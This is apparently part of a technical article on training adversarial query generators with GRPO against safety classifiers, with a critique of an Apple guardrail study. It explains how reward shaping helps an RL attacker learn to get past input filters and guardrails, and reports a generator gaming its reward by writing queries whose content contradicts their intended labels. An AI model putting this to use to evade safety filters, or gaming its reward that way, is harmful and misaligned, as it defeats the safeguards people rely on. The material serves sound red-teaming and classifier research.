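Clipping takes effect if the developer takes a second step on the same batch. Query 4's ratio is now 37.1/25, or 1.48, so its term in the formula no longer raises its probability. The other three queries have ratios between 0.81 and 0.89, and their probabilities continue to fall. Query 4's probability still rises, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but more slowly.

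### Groups that teach nothing

If all the variants in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the average. The advantage formula then gives 0/0, which developers set to zero. The group therefore affects the generator only through the KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

This happens often when the reward is pass-or-fail, for example 1 if the classifier labels a harmful query safe and 0 if it does not. The classifier only has to catch every variant in the group, or none of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a group as

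p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that a variant succeeds. At a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of groups of eight teach nothing, as with DuoGuard's preference pairs. Groups of 16 reduce the share to 44%, and groups of 64 to 4%. But if the classifier improves until only 1% of variants succeed, 53% of groups of 64 teach nothing.

The average success rate can be a poor guide to how many groups have no signal, because some seeds are far harder than others. Tava trained an attacker against a chat model with a pass-or-fail reward and groups of 16. Over three earlier runs, about 25% of the attacks succeeded. If every seed had been equally difficult, about 1% of the groups would have had no signal, but the recorded totals imply about 26%.

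The problem also gets worse during training. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to answer questions about driving scenes, and within 500 steps every group had equal rewards. In the adversarial loop, retraining the classifier can restore some variation in rewards within groups, but it can also make the classifier catch every query, leaving the generator with no successes to learn from.

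A graded reward avoids most of these empty groups. Suppose the classifier also catches query 4 in the worked example, with a probability of 0.95. A pass-or-fail reward would give four zeros, while the graded rewards would be 0.05, 0.11, 0.51 and 0.05, with advantages of −0.67, −0.39, +1.72 and −0.67. Query 3 has the highest reward, so the generator moves towards it, and later queries like it may get past the classifier. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) uses graded scores for this reason to train an attacker against a chat system with guardrails. If the system has an input filter, attacks that pass the filter but are refused also earn some credit. Otherwise a blocked request and a refused one would earn the same reward, and the attacker could not learn to get past the filter as a first step.

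Graded rewards do not always help, however. *Smooth Operator* (2026) compared pass-or-fail and graded rewards on a vision-language model that estimates distances and other spatial quantities. Under plain GRPO, accuracy was 54.4% with the pass-or-fail reward and 53.8% with the graded one. The paper attributes this to normalisation within groups, which it says obscures fine differences, though the gap is small enough to be chance. A generator may also have far fewer successes to learn from than models trained on other tasks. A mathematics model that gets 25% of its answers right already has plenty, but a generator facing a good classifier may have almost none and would then have only near misses to guide it.

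Developers can also keep the pass-or-fail reward and replace the empty groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, since a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway. Adversarial queries are short and similar in length, so every discarded group would probably add to the generation time. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples.

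The generator can also be trained against a fixed classifier before the loop begins. *Learning to Attack and Defend* did the equivalent with an attacker and a chat model. When both started untrained, the chat model came to resist almost every attack, since refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. As a result, the chat model's own rewards on harmful requests hardly varied. In a loop where the classifier learns from labelled examples, only the generator needs varied rewards.

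### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified two biases in the GRPO formula. One comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but leaves out this division.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the original formula as loudest about prompts that are almost decided. This is true of individual advantages. In a pass-or-fail group of eight with one success, that success has an advantage of 2.65, while in an evenly split group each success has an advantage of 1. It is not true of the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that on the first step, if k of the G variants succeed, the update equals

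σ × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Dr. GRPO scales the update by σ² instead of σ. An even split gives the largest σ, 0.5, and one success in eight gives 0.33. If the difference between the gradients is the same, the lopsided group's update is therefore 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO thus gives lopsided groups more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but still less than even groups.

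This extra weight may help a generator. A seed with one success in eight points to a mistake that the classifier rarely makes, which is the kind the developer is looking for. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, against 88% for Dr. GRPO after the same number of steps. But each simulated prompt had its own single adjustable number, so learning about one prompt could not help or harm another, unlike in a language model. The extra weight also falls on seeds where the classifier is wrong nearly every time, and the generator has little left to learn from those.

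Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend when the reward is graded, because it can give trivial differences as much weight as important ones. In the modified example, query 3 had an advantage of +1.72 although the classifier caught it. That is slightly more than query 4 received in the original group, where the classifier was confidently wrong. Under Dr. GRPO, the two advantages would be 0.33 and 2.08. In a more extreme case, the classifier gives three variants a probability of 0.99 and the fourth 0.98. Plain GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73. The difference of one percentage point could easily be noise, but it would affect the generator's update as strongly as a large difference would. Groups like this become common as the classifier improves.

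Liu, Kemik and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation but add 0.1 to it first, which would reduce that last advantage from 1.73 to 0.07. They also skip groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a developer who used the negative logarithm might need a different constant.

Dropping the division also has a drawback, because the logarithm in this reward has no upper limit. A supposedly harmful query that the classifier gives a 0.1% chance of being unsafe gets a reward of 6.9, and one such query could dominate a batch. The query may also be harmless, in which case the classifier was right. Adding a small constant to the denominator and capping the advantage seems safer. Liu, Kemik and colleagues cap the advantage at 4 in either direction.

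A related problem arises when the generator has more than one reward. A developer might add a score from 0 to 1 for how well a variant fits its intended label. If the classifier's loss varies much more than this score, the loss will determine nearly all of the combined advantage. *Learning to Attack and Defend* normalises each reward within the group before adding them. Without this step, the trained chat model's average attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, rose from 21.8% to 30.4%. Results varied widely across the three runs without normalisation of each reward, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

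### Length and clipping in short queries

The other bias comes from dividing by each variant's length. A failed variant with an advantage of −0.7 gives each token −0.07 if it has 10 tokens, but only −0.0175 if it has 40. Long failures are therefore penalised less per token and short successes are rewarded more, so a model learns to write shorter successful variants and longer failed ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that this may explain much of the growth in answer length during mathematical training, which many people had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that long texts count for more.

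The bias probably matters less for a generator, because a query is often a sentence or two, whereas mathematical answers can run to thousands of tokens. A filter like DuoGuard's also discards variants much longer or shorter than the seed. The bias would matter more for a generator that can wrap a request in a long fictional scene. Developers of attackers disagree on what to divide by. Tava divides by a constant, while Liu, Kemik and colleagues divide by length so that long attacks do not dominate the update.

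Clipping holds back rare words more than common ones. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With an upper limit of 1.2, the first can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while the second can rise almost to 1. This slows the generator's discovery of new attacks, because an unusual word may be what made a query succeed. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28, which would let the rare token reach 0.0128. This small increase adds up over many batches.

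Some published versions of GRPO apply the ratio to a whole text, including those in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacker and a chat model together. This ratio is the product of all the token ratios. If each token in a 30-token query becomes just 1% more likely, the product is 1.35, already past the limit. Two developers who both report using GRPO with ε at 0.2 may therefore let their generators change by very different amounts per batch.

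The main differences are as follows:

| | GRPO as first published | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by the standard deviation | yes | no | yes |
| Divides the loss by | each text's length | a constant | all tokens in the group |
| Upper limit on the ratio | 1 + ε | 1 + ε | 1.28 |
| Groups with equal rewards | kept, without effect | kept, without effect | replaced |
| KL penalty | yes | no | no |

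The size of the improvement from these corrections is uncertain. *DAPO* added its changes one at a time and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50. Replacing the empty groups contributed 8 points of the 20-point gain, the higher clipping limit 2 and the new length rule 1, though these contributions may depend on the order in which the changes were added. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants on a 1-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the standard formula scored 52.6%, so Dr. GRPO's average gain was smaller than the difference between its two runs. All of these tests used mathematics. For a generator, the treatment of groups with equal or nearly equal rewards will probably matter most.

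### GRPO compared with REINFORCE, PPO and DPO

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, works poorly here without a baseline, which is an average subtracted from each reward. The reward is the negative logarithm of a probability, which is never negative, so REINFORCE would raise the probability of every query it sampled, including those that the classifier caught. The probability of successful queries would rise faster, and over enough samples this would give the right result, but the updates would be very noisy. Subtracting the group's average reward solves most of the problem. Bay and Yearick show that this is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to RLOO, which compares each variant with the average of the others. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, Dr. GRPO is therefore REINFORCE with a good baseline. Liu, Kemik and colleagues use this simpler approach, keeping GRPO's advantages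 but leaving out the ratio and its clipping.

*RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark of learned attackers, reports that earlier ones usually used PPO. Unlike GRPO, PPO can learn from a single variant per seed, but this advantage matters little here because the loop needs several variants per seed anyway. GRPO's group average needs nothing beyond those variants, while PPO's value model takes up memory and has to be updated as the classifier changes.

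The choice between GRPO and DPO is closer. DPO takes less compute, but it learns from variants that an earlier version of the generator wrote. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of using older outputs in mathematics by training a model on its own correct answers, taken either from the initial model or from the current one. Both versions did about equally well at first, but training on the current model's answers did clearly better later, when that model had moved far from the initial one. A generator trained for only one or two short rounds might therefore lose little by using DPO.

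Results from training attackers and chat models together are mixed. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which presents AdvGame, got better results with DPO-type updates than with GRPO, but notes that better settings or rewards might have changed this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* later trained both the attacker and the chat model with GRPO without instability. It compared its chat model with those from AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, the latter of which uses a relative of PPO without a value model. All three chat models started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates, and DAN is a set of role-playing jailbreaks.

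| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam (REINFORCE++) | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame (DPO-type) | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* (GRPO) | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |

The DPO-type method produced the chat model that was hardest to attack, but that model refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. The GRPO model refused no more of these prompts than the untrained model did. The systems also differ in their rewards and training data, so the algorithm may explain little of the gap. These figures are for the defending chat models, whereas only the generator learns by reinforcement in the loop. On present evidence, the case for training a generator with GRPO rather than DPO rests more on GRPO's use of fresh text and graded rewards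 than on any direct comparison. Apple's researchers chose GRPO with an altered objective for their generator.

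## Apple's experiment with a 300-million-parameter classifier

In a study published in July 2025, Ilin and colleagues trained a generator with a modified GRPO loss against a small safety classifier, then retrained the classifier on the generator's queries. They report scores after GRPO for only one test set, ToxicChat. The first round of GRPO made almost no difference there, and the second made the classifier clearly worse. The study is valuable mainly because they published these results and read the generated queries to find out what had gone wrong.

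### The models and the synthetic data

The classifier is Lite-Oute-1-300M-Instruct, a language model with 300 million parameters and an added final layer that outputs a probability for each label. The generator is dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b, an "uncensored" model with 7 billion parameters.

Ilin and colleagues chose the small classifier after comparing it with Mistral-7B. On ToxicChat, Mistral-7B scored an F1 of 0.207 and an AUPR of 0.112, and the small model scored 0.231 and 0.227. Both did very poorly, since a random ranking would have an AUPR of about 0.07, the share of queries that are toxic. Lin and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.721 with RoBERTa-base, an older and smaller model, trained on the dataset's training half. Apple's researchers probably made a mistake in training or testing both models, so their comparison is weak evidence that a larger classifier would not help.

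The researchers then produced a million synthetic queries, half meant to be safe and half unsafe. Experts wrote seed examples for each category of risk, including borderline cases. Language models expanded the seeds into lists of related terms, put the terms into templates and varied the tone. Paraphrases of existing queries made up 200,000 of the total.

On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 queries raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59 and AUPR from 0.44 to 0.67, but with the full million, F1 was only 0.55 and AUPR 0.56. On WildGuard, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.78 with 100,000 queries and rose to 0.86 with a million.

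### Cleaning the data and choosing hard examples

Synthetic queries often have false labels, so Ilin and colleagues looked for training examples that the classifier still got wrong after repeated training. Their cleaning method trains the classifier on

J = L − H(L), with H(L) = −Σ pₙ log pₙ

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss and H is the entropy of the losses in a batch. They do not define pₙ, but it is most likely each example's share of the batch's total loss. Subtracting the entropy then encourages the classifier to spread its loss evenly over the examples. On WildGuard's training set, the losses formed three separate humps, which they interpret as safe examples, unsafe examples and anomalies, and they removed the hump with the highest losses. With the ordinary loss there was no obvious place to cut.

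Their justification is that a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for given parameters. That is true for a variable with a fixed variance, but the entropy in this formula is highest when all the losses are equal, so the argument does not explain the humps. Cleaning raised F1 on all four test sets, including from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat and from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard, but AUPR fell slightly on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

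Ilin and colleagues next choose examples to train the generator on. They compute the small classifier's loss on every training example, drop the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, and keep the remaining examples whose loss is above the dataset's average. They call these examples "hard but learnable".

The two cuts can conflict because a well-trained classifier has many losses near zero and a few large ones. Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 1.20 and 3.00. The average is 0.48, and dropping the two highest-loss examples leaves none above it. If the average is computed over only the remaining eight, it is 0.08, and two examples are above it. The paper does not report how many examples remained after both cuts.

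The idea comes from Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), who used a small language model to choose training text for a larger one in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*. They warn that a model's losses may be heavily biased on data it has already trained on, so they scored the text with an early version of the small model that had seen little of it. Apple's researchers instead scored examples with a classifier already trained on them. By then the classifier has learned most of the examples that are difficult but correctly labeled, so a larger share of the remaining high losses will come from wrong labels. Even in the original setting, selection raised the larger model's average score on 28 tasks only from 47.9 to 48.3.

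Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the selected examples and had it write 10,000 new queries for the classifier to train on. The generator writes each query from one of two fixed instructions, without the seed that DuoGuard's generator gets. One instruction is to write a query with unsafe content, and the other is to write a prompt that sounds as if a person wrote it. The query's intended label depends only on which instruction the generator received.

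### How the printed objective differs from standard GRPO

For the adversarial stage, Ilin and colleagues give the objective as

J(π) = Σᵢ clip(π_new/π_old, 1−ε, 1+ε) · Rᵢ − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

Here π_old is the generator from the previous iteration, β is 0.01, and Rᵢ is the reward minus the batch's average, divided by the batch's standard deviation.

Standard GRPO compares a query only with others written for the same prompt. With just two instructions, a batch written under one of them would be a single GRPO group, so the advantages would be the same as in standard GRPO. If a batch mixes the two, queries meant to be safe are compared with queries meant to be unsafe. The table shows an invented batch in which the classifier is weaker on unsafe queries. The reward is the negative logarithm of the probability in the second column.

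| Intended label | Probability of that label | Advantage over the whole batch | Advantage within its own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.50 | −0.16 | −1.21 |
| unsafe | 0.30 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| unsafe | 0.20 | +0.93 | +0.15 |
| unsafe | 0.08 | +2.03 | +1.52 |
| safe | 0.95 | −0.93 | −0.69 |
| safe | 0.95 | −0.93 | −0.69 |
| safe | 0.90 | −0.87 | −0.32 |
| safe | 0.67 | −0.52 | +1.71 |

When advantages are computed over the whole batch, every safe query gets a negative one, even the query the classifier found hardest. The update makes all four safe queries less likely, so probability moves to texts that the generator did not write in this batch, which may be better queries or nonsense. The degenerate outputs that Ilin and colleagues published all come from the safe instruction, which fits this explanation, though they do not say whether their batches were mixed. Comparing over the batch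 does avoid a problem with comparing within groups, where the last query gets +1.71, more than any unsafe query gets, although the classifier labelled it correctly.

The KL penalty departs further from standard GRPO, where it measures distance from a reference model that stays fixed for at least a whole round. Here it measures distance from π_old, the same model that appears in the probability ratio. If π_old is the generator that wrote the current batch, the penalty starts each batch at its minimum, zero, and has no effect on the first update. It somewhat limits later updates on the same batch, then resets to zero for the next batch.

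The total drift can then grow without limit. If each of 50 batches makes some token 5% more likely, the token ends up 11.5 times as likely as at the start. The 50 separate penalties add up to only 0.06 by GRPO's usual estimate, before multiplication by β, whereas the penalty measured from the original model would be 1.53. If "iteration" instead means a whole round of the loop, the penalty limits drift only within each round, as in the iterative version of GRPO.

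The formula also leaves out the minimum that standard GRPO takes of the clipped and unclipped products. The minimum matters when an update has moved a query's probability in the wrong direction. If training on other queries makes a successful query 30% less likely, its ratio is 0.7, which is outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Standard GRPO would still push the query's probability back up. The printed formula clips the ratio to a constant 0.8, so the query no longer affects the update.

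The strangest part is the reward, which the paper gives as

r = −Σₜ Σᵥ y log ŷ

with t running over the tokens of the text and v over the vocabulary. This is a language model's loss on a text, a measure of how unlikely its words are. A safety classifier chooses between two labels and has no use for a sum over a vocabulary. Taken literally, the formula would give a reward of 23 to ten tokens that each had a probability of 0.1, and 92 to ten tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The generator would earn most by writing long strings of improbable words, whether or not the classifier mislabelled them.

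The formula probably comes from *Diversity-Promoting GAN* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2018), which Ilin and colleagues cite for this type of reward. Xu and colleagues wanted a text generator to stop repeating stock phrases. They found that an ordinary discriminator spotted almost 99% of the generated text, so most texts received a reward near zero. They replaced the discriminator with a language model and used its loss, averaged over the words, as the reward. They also trained the language model to give real text a high loss and generated text a low one, so that the generator could not maximize its reward by writing gibberish. Nothing in Apple's classifier training has this effect.

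Elsewhere in their paper, Ilin and colleagues describe the reward as the classifier's loss, and the generator's behaviour suggests that they used this. The generator learned to write queries that contradicted their intended labels, which raises the classifier's loss but does not make the words less probable.

### Scores on ToxicChat

The four classifiers in the main comparison started from the same cleaned mixture of ToxicChat, WildGuard and SALAD-Bench, another collection of unsafe queries.

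| Training | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data only | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus queries from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus queries after one round of GRPO | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus queries after a second round of GRPO | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Ilin and colleagues say that fine-tuning the generator gave the greatest improvement, which is true of AUPR, but F1 fell by 11 points, probably because the classifier began to flag too many queries at its usual threshold. HarmBench contains only harmful queries, so its F1 scores can be converted into recall, which rose from 72% to 78% after this step. A classifier that flags more queries of every kind would do better on HarmBench and raise more false alarms on ToxicChat, where the great majority of queries are harmless. Precision and recall on ToxicChat would show whether this happened, but the paper does not give them.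 Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports both kinds of error separately for this reason.

The first round of GRPO barely changed the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat, which fell from 0.572 to 0.566. The test half of ToxicChat has 5,083 queries, of which about 360 are toxic. If the classifier caught 70% of those, the fall would mean about nine more errors. When Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on ToxicChat five times, the standard deviation of F1 between runs was 1.2 points, twice the size of this fall. Ilin and colleagues give only one figure for each setup, which doesn't show how much their results vary between runs.

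Their description of this setup is also inconsistent. They write that GRPO replaced ordinary fine-tuning, but their label for the row suggests that they used both. Either way, GRPO brought no improvement over fine-tuning alone.

The second round's results are harder to attribute to chance. F1 fell by almost ten points and AUPR by eight, leaving both lower than before the classifier had seen any of the generator's queries. Resetting the threshold could recover some of the lost F1, but it would not change AUPR, which depends on how the classifier ranks examples. Ilin and colleagues write that the gains tend to converge after one iteration, which understates the decline.

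Even the rise in AUPR from fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the choice of hard examples. As with DuoGuard, the paper lacks a control in which the classifier trains on 10,000 queries from the untrained generator. A related experiment suggests that training on such queries could work well. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier with 435 million parameters to imitate Llama Guard 3. Adding queries from a language model that was only prompted raised the classifier's average AUPR over four test sets from 0.796 to 0.836, while adding queries from a trained generator raised it to just 0.805. That generator was rewarded for queries that Llama Guard 3 rated harmful, rather than being trained against the classifier, so the result shows only that training a generator can help less than prompting one.

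### Collapse, false labels and trivial queries

Ilin and colleagues tried PPO and REINFORCE before settling on GRPO, but the generator quickly collapsed when the rewards lacked variety. In their published examples, it produced repetitive code comments, long runs of the word "and", and rows of symbols. They say this can happen when the generator moves too far from the original model or when gradients are very large, and that the output looks the same in both cases.

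They attribute the collapse to PPO and REINFORCE being less constrained than GRPO. This makes sense for REINFORCE, but PPO uses the same clipping as GRPO and often a KL penalty too. Without the settings or training curves for these runs, it is hard to know whether GRPO was more stable or just better tuned. They also report no measure of variety among the readable queries, so the generator could have narrowed to a few kinds of query without anyone noticing.

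GRPO avoided the collapse, but the generator learned another way to raise its reward. When neither fine-tuning nor GRPO gave the expected gains at first, Ilin and colleagues read the generated queries. They found that the generator had written unsafe queries when instructed to write safe ones, and vice versa. These label flips raised the reward because it depended only on the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trained on the wrong labels.

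The paper does not report how many of the 10,000 queries had flipped, and its five examples of "safe" queries are less clear-cut than its account suggests. One asks how to manipulate people and is plausibly unsafe. The requests for a paper on green energy and for a history project on mass shootings are harmless. Another asks to be shown how to do "it", which can't be labeled without context. Some of these may be harmless queries that a classifier wrongly flags, which is exactly what the loop is for. The paper also describes a filter in which several language models vote on each label, but gives no results for it.

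Ilin and colleagues found that the classifier needed at least three passes through its training data before they trained the generator against it. With fewer passes, the generator could get high rewards for trivial queries, and the classifier overfitted to them. Training doesn't push the generator toward subtler queries as long as simple ones get high rewards.

### The similarity filter

The study's best F1 and AUPR on ToxicChat, 0.77 and 0.79, came from a method with no reinforcement learning. Ilin and colleagues took the synthetic queries generated from ToxicChat and kept only those that resembled real ones, using a similarity cutoff of 0.60. To measure similarity, they used Lee and colleagues' classifier to convert each query into a vector, or list of numbers, and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The written procedure compares each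 synthetic query with the average of the real queries in its class, but the formula uses the closest real query.

The fair baseline for this result is the same million queries unfiltered, which gave 0.55 and 0.56. Filtering added more than 20 points, which suggests that many of the synthetic queries were hurting the classifier's performance.

Comparing the filter with GRPO is harder because the filtered data came only from ToxicChat, while the GRPO experiments used three datasets and a different cleaning method. The filter also used an outside classifier trained on Llama Guard 3's labels.

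A more serious concern is that Ilin and colleagues do not make clear where in ToxicChat they got the real queries used for comparison, which they call validation examples. Lin and colleagues divided the dataset only into a training half and a test half. The score is sound if the validation examples came from the training half, but if they came from the test half, the filter selected training data for resembling the test data, and the score is too high.

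The filter favours queries like those real users send, whereas the generator is rewarded for queries unlike those the classifier already handles. ToxicChat consists of ordinary traffic, which gives the filter an advantage, and a classifier that does well on ToxicChat may still be easy to attack. The filter needs far fewer resources than reinforcement learning, so a developer who wants a better score on ordinary traffic should probably try it first.

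### The claim to outperform larger models

Ilin and colleagues claim in their abstract that small models match or surpass larger ones at moderating content, and that adversarial training makes the classifier more resilient to attack. To support the first claim, they compare their classifier with the best scores in Lee and colleagues' paper, which come from several models, some of them small. The classifier in this comparison was trained on queries from the fine-tuned generator, before any GRPO.

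| Test set and measure | Apple's classifier | Best earlier score | Model with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, F1 | 0.572 | 0.669 | Aegis-Guard (7B) |
| ToxicChat, AUPR | 0.783 | 0.755 | HarmAug (435M) |
| WildGuard, F1 | 0.848 | 0.758 | HarmAug (435M) |
| WildGuard, AUPR | 0.914 | 0.838 | Lee and colleagues' baseline that used a trained generator (435M) |
| HarmBench, F1 | 0.874 | 0.861 | Llama Guard 2 (8B) |
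| OpenAI Moderation, F1 | 0.615 | 0.814 | Llama Guard 2 (8B) |
| OpenAI Moderation, AUPR | 0.751 | 0.887 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |

The wins on WildGuard and HarmBench are weak evidence of a better classifier, because Lee and colleagues had the classifiers judge pairs of prompts and responses on those test sets, while Apple's researchers used only the prompts. HarmBench also has no harmless prompts, so Apple's classifier could not raise a false alarm there.

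Both papers used only the prompts from ToxicChat, but only Apple's classifier had trained on that dataset's training half. A fairer comparison is with the model in LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*, which ToxicChat's creators trained on their own data in January 2024. Its F1 is 0.822 and its AUPR 0.885, both higher than any in the Apple study, including the similarity filter's. Apple's classifier is far behind on OpenAI Moderation, which was not in its training mixture. Ilin and colleagues suspect that this test covers kinds of harm missing from their training data.

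The claim about resilience has even less support. Apple's researchers report no separate test on attacks that the classifier had not seen, and no results outside ToxicChat for either classifier trained after GRPO. WildGuard's test set includes adversarial prompts, but the researchers give only a combined score for adversarial and direct prompts. Later papers can easily repeat the more favourable account. For example, *Fence* (2026), also a paper on small safety classifiers, describes the study as training small models on data from a process guided by reinforcement learning. It does not mention that the classifier got worse when Apple's researchers repeated that process.

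## Hard queries and queries with the wrong label

Retraining a classifier on its mistakes helps only if they really are mistakes. A *hard query* is one whose intended label is true and which the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong. With L for the intended label, T for the true label and C(L | q) for the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label, query q is hard if

L = T and C(L | q) ≤ 0.5 + m

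Here 0.5 is the usual threshold and m is a small margin, such as 0.1. The second condition depends on the classifier, so a query can stop being hard after a round of retraining. The first condition is independent of the classifier and can't be measured from its output.

### Other reasons for a classifier to disagree with a label

Suppose the generator has to write a harmful query about a medicine but instead writes a question about what dose is safe. The intended label "unsafe" is then wrong (a label flip), and a classifier that labels the query safe is correct.

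*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) divides hard examples into mislabelled, outlying and atypical ones. An atypical example is rare but valid, and a developer may want more like it. An outlier comes from outside the population the data should represent, and a developer will usually want to remove it. Most hard queries are atypical, such as a harmful request in a wording that few users would choose. The rows of symbols that Apple's generator produced when it collapsed are outliers, and labelling them harmful or harmless means little.

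Seedat and colleagues formally define mislabelling as a change to the label that leaves the example unchanged. In the loop, the generator instead changes the text until its fixed label no longer fits. Seedat and colleagues point out that most tests of methods for finding troublesome examples assume that every example is equally likely to be mislabelled. This is far from true in the loop, because the reward favours queries whose correct label has changed and which the classifier classifies correctly. A cleaning method that works on random errors may therefore do much worse here.

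A borderline query has no settled true label because people disagree about it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measures disagreement by the entropy of the annotators' labels,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of annotators who choose "unsafe". H is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split eight to two, and 1 if they split evenly. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages, has a middle class called "sensitive", on which annotators agreed much less than on "safe" and "harmful". Some of that is by construction, since a text also went into the middle class when the annotators reached no majority.

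### Why classifier error cannot separate them

The reward −log C(L | q) depends only on the intended label and the classifier's probability. Four very different queries can therefore earn the same reward:

| Query | Intended label | True label | Probability of intended label | Reward | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard query | unsafe | unsafe | 0.05 | 3.00 | corrects a mistake |
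| Label flip | unsafe | safe | 0.05 | 3.00 | creates false alarms |
| Borderline query | unsafe | disputed | 0.05 | 3.00 | commits the classifier to one side |
| Outlier | unsafe | neither | 0.05 | 3.00 | little use on real traffic |

If the fourth query in the earlier group of four is harmless, the classifier was right to give it only a 5% chance of being unsafe. But that query still gets the only positive advantage, +1.71, and the update makes the generator less likely to produce the three harmful queries.

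Label flips also become a larger share of the apparent errors as the classifier improves. Suppose 5% of the generated queries have false labels, and the classifier finds the true label with accuracy a on all of them. The share of label flips among the queries it seems to get wrong is

0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95(1 − a))

This share is 32% for a classifier that is 90% accurate, 50% at 95% accuracy, and 84% at 99%. A generator that learns from the reward would then produce more flips than the original 5%, because flips are easy to write. A flip only has to be harmless, whereas a hard query has to conceal a harmful request while keeping it intact.

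### What a false label does to the classifier

If the developer adds only misclassified variants to the training pool, just one of the four queries goes in, the harmless one labeled "unsafe". If the developer adds all four, the usual training loss pulls on the classifier's score for each query with a strength of 1 − C(L | q). These strengths are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.95, so the falsely labeled query still accounts for 63% of the total.

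After retraining, the classifier flags that query and probably other harmless queries like it. The generator then no longer gets a reward for such queries when they are mislabeled "unsafe", so it shifts to harmless queries that the classifier still labels safe. Over several rounds, false alarms can spread from one kind of harmless query to another.

A loop that also generates queries meant to be safe can repair some of this damage. The generator then earns rewards for harmless queries that the classifier has begun to flag, and these go into the pool with the correct label. But if the developer keeps the old data, the pool will contain similar texts with opposite labels, and a classifier trained on both will tend to give such texts scores near the middle.

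Labelling a harmful query "safe" is worse for a guardrail than labelling a safe query "harmful", because it trains the classifier to let similar requests through. A developer who measures progress on the generator's own queries will miss both problems, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

### Is the reward at fault, or the optimiser?

Ilin and colleagues blamed the label flips in Apple's experiment on a reward that measured only how difficult a query was to classify. The argument applies to any optimiser. PPO, GRPO and DPO all make high-reward text more likely, so they treat a flip and a hard query with the same reward alike. A better optimiser would only find the flips sooner. The KL penalty offers little protection either, because a harmless question is ordinary text that the reference model readily writes, so it may incur a smaller penalty than an elaborate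 disguise.

This seems right, although the method affects how bad the problem gets. A good classifier is usually confident about plainly harmless text, so a graded reward is highest for the queries whose labels are most obviously wrong. DuoGuard's preference pairs count every error equally, so they give these queries no extra weight.

The obvious reply is that a developer can keep classifier error as the reward and check the label separately. The reward becomes

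R(q) = V(q, L) × −log C(L | q)

where V is 1 if the check confirms the intended label and 0 if it does not. *DARWIN* multiplies a check into its attack objective in the same way. In the group of four, the harmless query's reward falls to 0, and the advantages become −0.57, −0.30, +1.70 and −0.83. Query 3, a harmful query that the classifier only just caught, now gets the positive advantage.

The developer could instead drop the harmless query from the group. The remaining advantages would be −0.83, −0.57 and +1.41, which also favour query 3 but don't discourage flips. A reward of zero discourages flips, but it equally discourages any hard query that the check rejects by mistake, so dropping doubtful queries is safer when the check is unreliable.

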